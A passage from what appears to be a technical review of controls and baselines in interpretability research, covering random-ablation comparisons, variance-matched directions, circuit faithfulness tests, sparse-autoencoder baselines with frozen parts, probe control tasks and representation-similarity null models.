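Whatever the replacement value, the usual control is to ablate many random sets of the same size and see where the chosen set's effect falls among theirs.

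Huang did this for five heads in GPT-2 small, chosen for their importance in copying a repeated sequence of words. On new examples, ablating a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412.

These heads clearly matter more than most, but perhaps not for copying in particular. Huang also measured the damage to arithmetic, using log-probability because GPT-2 small already got every sum wrong, so its accuracy could not fall. Ablating the chosen heads hurt copying more than arithmetic by 0.139, a difference that random sets of heads matched or beat in about 8% of draws. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it in 27% of draws.

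Matching by layer matters because the chosen parts often cluster in certain layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies heads that focus on particular sentences in a model's reasoning, and these heads are more common in late layers. Its control removes the same number of other heads from each layer as the real ablation does. When the ablation removed 512 heads, this was impossible in some layers. If 60% of a layer's heads are in the chosen set, only 40% remain, so a control of equal size must include some of the chosen heads.

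The number of random sets also matters. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Earlier studies had found such heads by which parts of an image they attend to, and had compared them with a single random set. Kadir and Sonntag forced each set to attend to one region of the image and measured how far the model's answer followed. Individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, while the 12 discovered sets scored from −0.30 to 0.17. A comparison with only one random set could have made almost any of the discovered sets look special or useless, depending on which random set was drawn.

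Blocking the heads' attention to the image gave a clearer result. Two of the discovered sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, which is 17 to 19 standard deviations above the 250 random sets, whose scores were close to zero. With only 20 random sets, neither result would have been significant after correcting for the 12 sets tested, because the smallest possible p-value before correction would have been 1/21, or 0.048.

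Parts can also differ in how much they write to the residual stream. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), removing one head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with a similar activation norm, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with a similar output-weight norm. To match SAE features by size, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the chosen features.

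A control can be matched too closely. A head may write a large output because it does important work, and a control matched on output size would then hide some of the head's importance. Such a control tests whether the content of the output matters beyond its size. A claim that the head matters at all does not need to pass that test.

### Why a random direction is an easy comparison

Researchers also ablate single directions, each time removing every activation's component along the chosen direction. The usual control is an isotropic random direction, which has the same weakness here as it does for steering vectors.

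Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and u a direction of length 1. The share of the variance along u is

uᵀΣu / tr(Σ)

where tr(Σ), the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total variance. For an isotropic random direction, the average of uuᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d, so the average share is exactly 1/d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction therefore removes on average 0.024% of the variance, however unevenly the variance is spread.

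Directions found in real data usually account for far more variance than random ones. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned directions accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations. Random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%, and none of the 500 draws matched the learned direction's share in any set. Removing the learned direction therefore removes many times more of the activation than removing a random one, whatever the learned direction represents.

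Published papers still use this kind of control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a direction linked to derailed responses from all 80 layers of a model. In two tests of 50 responses, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed. The random ablation did reword most responses, but it removed far less. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the control was a single random subspace, which reduced misalignment by only 0.7%. The paper acknowledges that it didn't run a control using directions the model uses equally, so the result can't show whether the effect is specific to this subspace or common to any well-used one.

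A variance-matched direction removes this advantage. One way to build it is to draw a random direction a from the span of the top few principal components and another, b, from the span of the rest, and mix them:

u = cos θ · a + sin θ · b

Because a and b lie in separate sets of principal components, their variances add without a cross term, and u has variance s_a cos²θ + s_b sin²θ. To reach a target variance s, set

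cos²θ = (s − s_b) / (s_a − s_b)

If the real direction holds 3% of the variance, a holds 10% and b holds 0.01%, then cos²θ is 0.30. Repeating this with new draws of a and b gives a distribution of controls that each remove as much variance as the real direction. If the ablation sets the component to zero instead of its mean, the controls should match the real direction's mean square, since the ablation then removes the average as well. For steering, Luo and colleagues used a rougher control, principal-component directions, which have high variance but don't match the real direction's variance exactly.

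Matching controls by variance fails when one direction holds most of the variance. In a model where the first principal component holds 97% of the variance, any direction with half the total variance has a squared cosine of at least 0.5 with that component. The controls are then partial copies of one another, and of the real direction if it also has high variance.

### Testing whole circuits

A circuit is a small subnetwork that supposedly performs a task. Researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, for example as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. The published figure for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is 87%.

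Miller and colleagues found that this figure depends heavily on the ablation method. The original study mean-ablated whole heads at specific token positions. The median was well above 100% when they instead ablated the connections between parts, which matches the description of the circuit more closely. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position also lowered the scores. Seven earlier circuit studies each used a different combination of these choices.

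The order of averaging also matters. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before taking the percentage gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. In the real data, some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

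A random circuit run through the same ablation gives such a score something to be compared with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six known circuits, two that researchers had built into compiled models and four that they had discovered in trained ones. They started with three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about equally often.
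- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection should matter more than one on a randomly added path.

The two built-in circuits passed every test. Among the discovered circuits, one for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and one for comparing years passed none. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the year circuit's could be removed without much effect on faithfulness. A pass on equivalence or independence only means that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

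The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. For each comparison, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits by following random paths from input to output. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30% of it. A large random circuit can do well just by containing the real one, so Shi and colleagues also computed the probability of that happening.

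Removing a circuit was less informative than keeping it. All four discovered circuits did more damage when removed than random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one. For the IOI and year circuits, replacing the whole model's activations with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This is probably because replacing everything yields the model's ordinary answer to the altered prompt, while replacing a part mixes two prompts. That would be another case of spoofing, which fits with the effect disappearing under zero ablation.

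Li and Janson's results support this reading. When they replaced the rest of the model with optimal constants, the best circuit as large as the published IOI circuit had only 29% less excess loss than the published one. With other replacements, circuits smaller than the published one had 84% to 85% less. Much of the published circuit's apparent weakness may therefore have come from how researchers replaced the rest of the model.

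The *MIB* (2025) benchmark averages over many circuit sizes instead of choosing one. One of its scores is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists results for Llama 3.1 in which random circuits score 0.74 to 0.75. A method that scored 0.37 would be halfway between random and perfect.

### When other parts compensate

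Many of the errors so far make a part look more important or more special than it is. Ablation can also hide a part's importance, because other parts may compensate for the missing one. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer. Removing just one doesn't change the answer, so both look useless until someone removes them together.

Real models contain such backups. In the IOI task, when researchers ablate the heads that copy the name, other heads take over part of the job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. That model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a model during training, which some researchers had blamed for the backups.

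*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the answer with the drop when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, and the ablation has missed 60% of the head's contribution.

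Ahmad and colleagues argue that a model can partly recover from an ablation without detecting the damage and reacting to it. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53% to 57% of the effect. Many later neurons and directions already counteract that signal in the undamaged model. When the signal weakens, they counteract it less, so the answer partly survives.

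To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal instead of deleting it. The backups' contribution changed roughly in a straight line, whereas it would have stayed flat and then jumped if they switched on only after a failure. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 responded reliably, with 52 counteracting the signal and 16 reinforcing it. They picked these directions for their true-or-false vocabulary, so the proportions may not be typical. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at other strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. The main evidence comes from one kind of question, although seven heads in the IOI circuit followed the same pattern.

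Ablation can also make a part look too important by breaking a cancellation. Suppose that two SAE features contribute v + w and v − w to an activation, so that they sum to 2v. Removing either feature leaves a w term that the original sum did not contain. Delisle and Tan found this on a large scale in models with a dominant principal component. They ranked SAE features by the damage from removing each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. For the top features in four models, removing only the part outside the dominant component reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, which is consistent with broken cancellation. When they removed the dominant component before training the SAEs, 73% to 99.5% of the top features in the affected models recurred across random starts.

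To find backups, researchers can remove the main parts first and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone poorly distinguished the backups from other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance increased once the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. Removing the main heads may make the model more fragile in general, so the paper also tests whether the result depends on removing those three heads in particular.

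## Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also randomize part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the model it is used to study. If the SAE scores just as well with half of it fixed at random values, the score is not evidence that training found the right values for that half. Korznikov and colleagues applied this test to four scores that researchers often cite as evidence that SAE features are real.

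### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which holds one vector per feature. It processes an activation x in three steps:

1. For each feature j, the encoder computes wⱼ · x + βⱼ, where wⱼ is the feature's encoder vector and βⱼ its bias.
2. An activation function sets most of these values to zero. What is left is the feature's strength, zⱼ.
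3. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector dⱼ by its strength and adds the results to a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

If "Paris" has a strength of 3 on a city feature and 1 on a France feature, the rebuilt activation is b + 3d₁ + d₂. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping few features active. The designs differ mainly in the second step. ReLU removes negative values and relies on a penalty for total strength, TopK keeps the k largest values, BatchTopK keeps k on average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. (Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.)

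The hope is that models themselves store activations as sums of a few vectors from a large set, and that training recovers those vectors. Four scores serve as evidence:

- Explained variance measures how closely x̂ matches x.
- Automated interpretability (AutoInterp) uses two language models. One describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and the other uses the description to guess which of 100 further texts activate it. Half of them do, so guessing at random scores 0.5.
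- Sparse probing picks the one feature (or five) whose average strength differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and trains a classifier on it alone. Chance is again 0.5.
- RAVEL measures how precisely edits to the features change one attribute of an entity. An edit that does nothing gets about 0.5.

### Known features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and the correct number active at a time, then counted the true directions that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some decoder vector. A random dictionary would recover none, since the closest of 3,200 random vectors to a true direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.34.

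In the simpler setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) but still explained about 67% of the variance. A sparse dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong vectors.

In the second setting, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they do in language. The most common features appeared in 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

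These percentages weight every feature equally, however rarely it appears. Given the frequencies in the setup, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If the features TopK recovered were the most common ones, it missed very few of the occurrences in the data. The missing rare features could still matter, for example to a researcher looking for signs of deception.

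Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features occur independently, unlike real ones, and argue that realism would only make the task harder. That is not certain, because the artificial activations are also crowded. When k unrelated features are active in d dimensions, their interference with the reading of any one feature is about √(k/d) times the strength of a feature. This is 0.45 here, but 0.26 for 160 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the main language model in the study. (Nobody knows how many features are really active there.)

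Recovery also depends on the number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it kept 50 active features instead of 20. On *SynthSAEBench*, a larger artificial test with correlated and hierarchical features, Korznikov and colleagues measured the average best cosine between true and learned features. With 20 active features, it was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. With 100, it rose to 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others.

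### Three partly frozen SAEs

Real activations come without a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random decoder vectors, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps its random encoder vectors, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can move its decoder vectors, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

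The autoencoders were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The table gives results with 160 active features, listing BatchTopK first and JumpReLU second. The AutoInterp scores come from one BatchTopK run per version, and the other values are averages over three runs.

| Version | Explained variance | AutoInterp | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
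|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57, 0.58 | – | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48, 0.61 | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.62 |

The paper's main claim is that its baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. However, each figure comes from the best baseline for that score, which is the Frozen Decoder for probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for the other two. No single baseline comes close on every score. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is far behind on probing with five features, and the Frozen Decoder is far behind on explained variance and RAVEL.

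The RAVEL gap is wider when the scores are rescaled so that the floor of 0.5 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. In the paper's single runs with 160 or more active features, the BatchTopK Frozen Decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the trained SAE 0.72 to 0.74. After rescaling, these ranges become 0.14 to 0.24 and 0.44 to 0.48. The rescaled three-run averages are 0.11 for the Frozen Decoder and 0.44 for the trained SAE. The rescaling may be slightly unfair to the Frozen Decoder, because its poor reconstruction probably lowers the score it would get with no edit.

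At two other layers, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, RAVEL cannot distinguish the trained SAEs from the baselines. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. Hardly any of them beat doing nothing, so the close scores are weak evidence about whether the SAEs learned real features.

Statistical tests also give limited support for the claim that SAEs with random parts match trained ones. Across the three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three runs per version, a difference that is not significant may still be real.

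The AutoInterp results are the closest, but they are noisy because they come from one run with 200 features per SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin repeated such a test with 200 features and found a standard deviation of 0.010, so two runs on the same SAE can easily differ by 0.02 or more. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that such scores also depend on how researchers set up the explaining and scoring, which mainly affects comparisons between papers.

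### How far a soft-frozen vector can move

Most of the close results come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so their interpretation depends largely on whether its vectors are still essentially random. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a vector to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves 0.8 of its length along that direction and 0.6 along a perpendicular one. Two vectors that start at right angles can turn towards each other until their cosine is 0.96.

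Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature direction has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 random starts. But a vector can be useful without reaching the feature exactly. The nearest random start typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, and turning it 37 degrees toward the feature raises this to 0.67. In 2,304 dimensions, that is more than 30 standard deviations above the mean cosine for unrelated vectors.

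They also tried stricter limits. The table below adds the limiting case, the Frozen Decoder with the same kind of random start, along with RAVEL scores corrected with a floor of 0.5.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | RAVEL | RAVEL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
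| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 1.00 (Frozen Decoder) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that the probing and RAVEL scores fall little between 0.80 and 0.95. But RAVEL changes much more between 0.95 and 1.00, where letting each vector turn by up to 18 degrees triples the corrected score. A vector that stays close to its starting direction can still encode much of what the SAE has learned, so a good score for the Soft-Frozen Decoder is weak evidence that RAVEL gives random directions high scores.

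Ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting points early in training. After 10% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and many of its decoder vectors still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their initial values. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have confirmed, that SAEs reduce their error through small adjustments without finding new features. On this evidence, the Soft-Frozen Decoder is more like an ordinary SAE stopped early in training than a random SAE.

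### Which half of the SAE each score depends on

The Frozen Decoder's good probing results have a simpler explanation. Chanin damaged a trained 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two separate ways. The first was to shuffle the decoder vectors among the features. The second was to replace all the weights with random ones and set a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

| Version | Probing, five features | AutoInterp | RAVEL |
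|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder leaves probing and AutoInterp unchanged because both use only the encoder's output. The Frozen Decoder's encoder trains freely, so it can do well on these two scores even though its decoder vectors are random. The Frozen Encoder is the better control for them, and it did clearly worse than BatchTopK on single-feature probing (0.64 against 0.72) and much worse on AutoInterp.

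RAVEL scores do depend on the decoder. Both damaged SAEs scored 0.29, well below the 0.5 for leaving the model unchanged, so a bad reconstruction can score worse than no intervention.

An SAE with entirely random weights scored lower than a trained one on all six SAEBench metrics Chanin tested, so the metrics can distinguish the two. But the random SAE scored 0.744 on probing, high enough that Chanin warns someone might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE. On a scale where the random SAE scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, the trained SAE's probing score falls from 0.858 to 0.45.

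### Passing a probe by selection

A large random dictionary does well on probing because the test picks the best features from thousands. Suppose that two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, have average activations D standard deviations apart along the best direction. A feature whose direction has cosine c with the best one separates them by cD. If the classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold halfway between them has an accuracy of

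accuracy = Φ(cD/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 4.1, the best direction is right 98% of the time.

If the activations vary evenly over 200 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√200, or 0.07, with the best possible direction and is right about 56% of the time. The most accurate of 73,728 random directions should be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, with a cosine of 0.30 and an accuracy of about 73%. If the activations varied evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, the most accurate direction would reach only about 57%, so picking the best of many random directions helps most when the variation is concentrated in a few dimensions.

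The accuracy on new texts is real. It shows that the activations contain the concept and that the dictionary is large, but not that the SAE has learned a feature for the concept. The natural control is to run the same selection on a random dictionary of the same size.

Probing scores above this floor are still informative. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and compared their probing scores with how well their vectors matched the true features. For single features within the SAE's capacity, the rank correlation was 0.70. With 16 features per probe, the scores barely distinguished most of the SAEs. Almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, even though the average cosine between its vectors and their matched true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

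AutoInterp has a related weakness, because its non-activating texts are random. A description such as "sports" can separate football reports from random text even if the feature responds only to injuries. Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests with hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts, as stronger evidence. Another control is to swap the descriptions. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a random direction or single neuron often responded to passages written for a different feature's name (36–66% accuracy, compared with 2–4% for SAE features). A sparse random dictionary would be a harder comparison, because this one had no threshold and about half of its directions were active on any given word.

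A metric can correct for a trivial baseline and still be poor. SAEBench's test for removing a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, gives no credit for doing nothing. Yet on artificial data, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time on real activations, the scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping this test and a related one, and keeping a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

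### SAEs against ordinary probes

Even an SAE that clearly beats random dictionaries may be less useful than an ordinary linear probe on the same activations. The 113 datasets come from a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues. As Chanin summarizes it, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when there were few examples, when labels were noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data. (The detection scores in AxBench point the same way.)

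Some studies have reported an advantage for SAEs, but the choice of baseline can create one. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe positive results for SAE classifiers in Gemma, but the competing probe read only the last token's activation. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, an SAE probe that combined information from all tokens also looked good until they let the ordinary probe combine tokens too. The two sets of studies differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

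The choice of datasets also matters. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat existing SAEs on SAEBench's five probing datasets at both layers tested, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

SAEs also do poorly in some steering comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where a difference of means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two scores come from different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

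Comparisons with probes also have limits. A concept may need only one or two SAE features at one layer and many at another, so testing every concept at the same layer penalizes a probe that uses a few features more than a probe that uses the whole activation. An SAE can also suggest concepts nobody was looking for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. Classification accuracy does not measure this difference.

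### A verdict on the scores or on SAEs?

Korznikov and colleagues first concluded in their abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the later version, they softened this to a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence better supports the later wording, because a baseline that does well on a test makes the test less informative, but doesn't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, describes the two studies as complementary.

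Frozen versions of TopK were also competitive on real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success with artificial features does not carry over to language models. But if the benchmarks cannot detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they also cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines on the same data, use several random starts where feasible, and report the gap on each score separately. They did not test related tools such as transcoders, which imitate a component's computation instead of rebuilding its activation.

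Another approach is to train several SAEs from different random starts and check whether they find the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) recommends this as a supplement to interpretability scores, which can be high even when features do not recur. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that features recur either. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between two SAEs' decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries, though more training raised it.

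*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether similar features from two SAEs have similar effects. Li removed a feature of one SAE from a vision model, then separately removed the most similar feature of a second SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, although such SAEs reconstructed activations fairly well. In the vision model SigLIP, they explained 86% of the variance, compared with 90% for trained SAEs, but used four times as many active features.

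However, the random decoder had almost no chance of passing. By Li's formula for the error at the layer where the feature is removed, two features can agree this closely only if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87, and a random vector is almost never that close to a trained one. The control therefore rules out chance agreement, but two SAEs could still agree because the same training method gives both the same wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues could check for wrong features in the artificial data, where the true ones were known.

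## Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Shuffling the labels removes their link to the concept, and using an untrained network removes everything the network learned. Both controls leave the rest of the method unchanged. If the score hardly changes under one of them, it is not evidence that the method found what that control removed.

### Random tags for real words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. A probe may reach 97% accuracy because the activations encode part of speech, or because they identify the word and the probe has learned that word's usual tag.

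"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task to measure how much a probe can memorize. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag, drawn from the 45 real tags at their usual frequencies, and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. If every occurrence of "cat" had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new text, and the control would not measure memorization. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

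| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it can memorize almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not help on this task.

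*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn. Unlike selectivity, this does not require tuning the probe's size.

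A control score also depends on how easily a probe can read the word's identity from the activation, which is a property of the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the trained classifier with a prompted language model. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. Selectivity is safer for comparing probes on one set of activations than for comparing models.

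A control should preserve the shortcut that a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

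### Right angles between nonsense categories

Shuffled categories were central to a dispute about the geometry of concepts. In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent hierarchies of concepts in a regular way. After a rescaling similar to whitening, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent). Critics then found much the same geometry in random and nonsense sets of concepts.

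The simplex is almost unavoidable, since any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and the same holds for more points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The right angles can also arise without meaning. Take a simplified version in which a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and suppose that these word vectors are independent noise with squared length L. Let p be the average of n words, and c the average of m words chosen from those n. On average, p · c and p · p both equal L/n, so

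p · (c − p) ≈ L/n − L/n = 0

The right angle therefore appears because the words of the smaller category are also in the larger one, whatever the words are.

The type of shuffle therefore matters. If a researcher draws random words but keeps the small category inside the large one, the right angle remains. If the two categories share no words, p · c is zero, and the expected cosine between p and c − p is −1/√(1 + n/m), or −0.45 with 40 words in the large category and 10 in the small one. Even nested sets of random words would look special compared with this second control.

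Park and colleagues later shared results with new shuffling controls on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and the critics considered these controls much better. Park and colleagues also disputed one of the critics' examples, the vectors for joy and sadness, arguing that the two need not point in opposite directions because some contexts make both words more likely. The critics were still concerned about what this would mean for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

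### Are models converging?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one was trained on images and another on text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the language model's ability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores can also rise just because models get bigger.

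One cause is width. Suppose that two models each produce d numbers for n inputs, and that all of these are independent noise. Gröger and colleagues prove that the squared size of the cross-covariance between the models still averages d²/(n − 1). Linear CKA divides this by the size of each model's own covariance, which is about d + d²/n, so the floor is roughly

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the floor is 0.5 for models of width 1,024 and 0.8 for models of width 4,096. It is lower for real activations, because they vary mostly in fewer directions. Nearest-neighbour measures avoid the problem. One is mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. With k = 10, its floor is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

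The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both with a permutation null. They shuffled which caption went with which image, using the same shuffle at every layer, and recomputed the best score across layer pairs each time. This removes the pairing but leaves both sets of activations unchanged, including their anisotropy. They used the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the floor, computed the floor-corrected score, and set negative values to zero. The null has to include the search over layers, because in simulations on pure noise, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best one still gave inflated scores.

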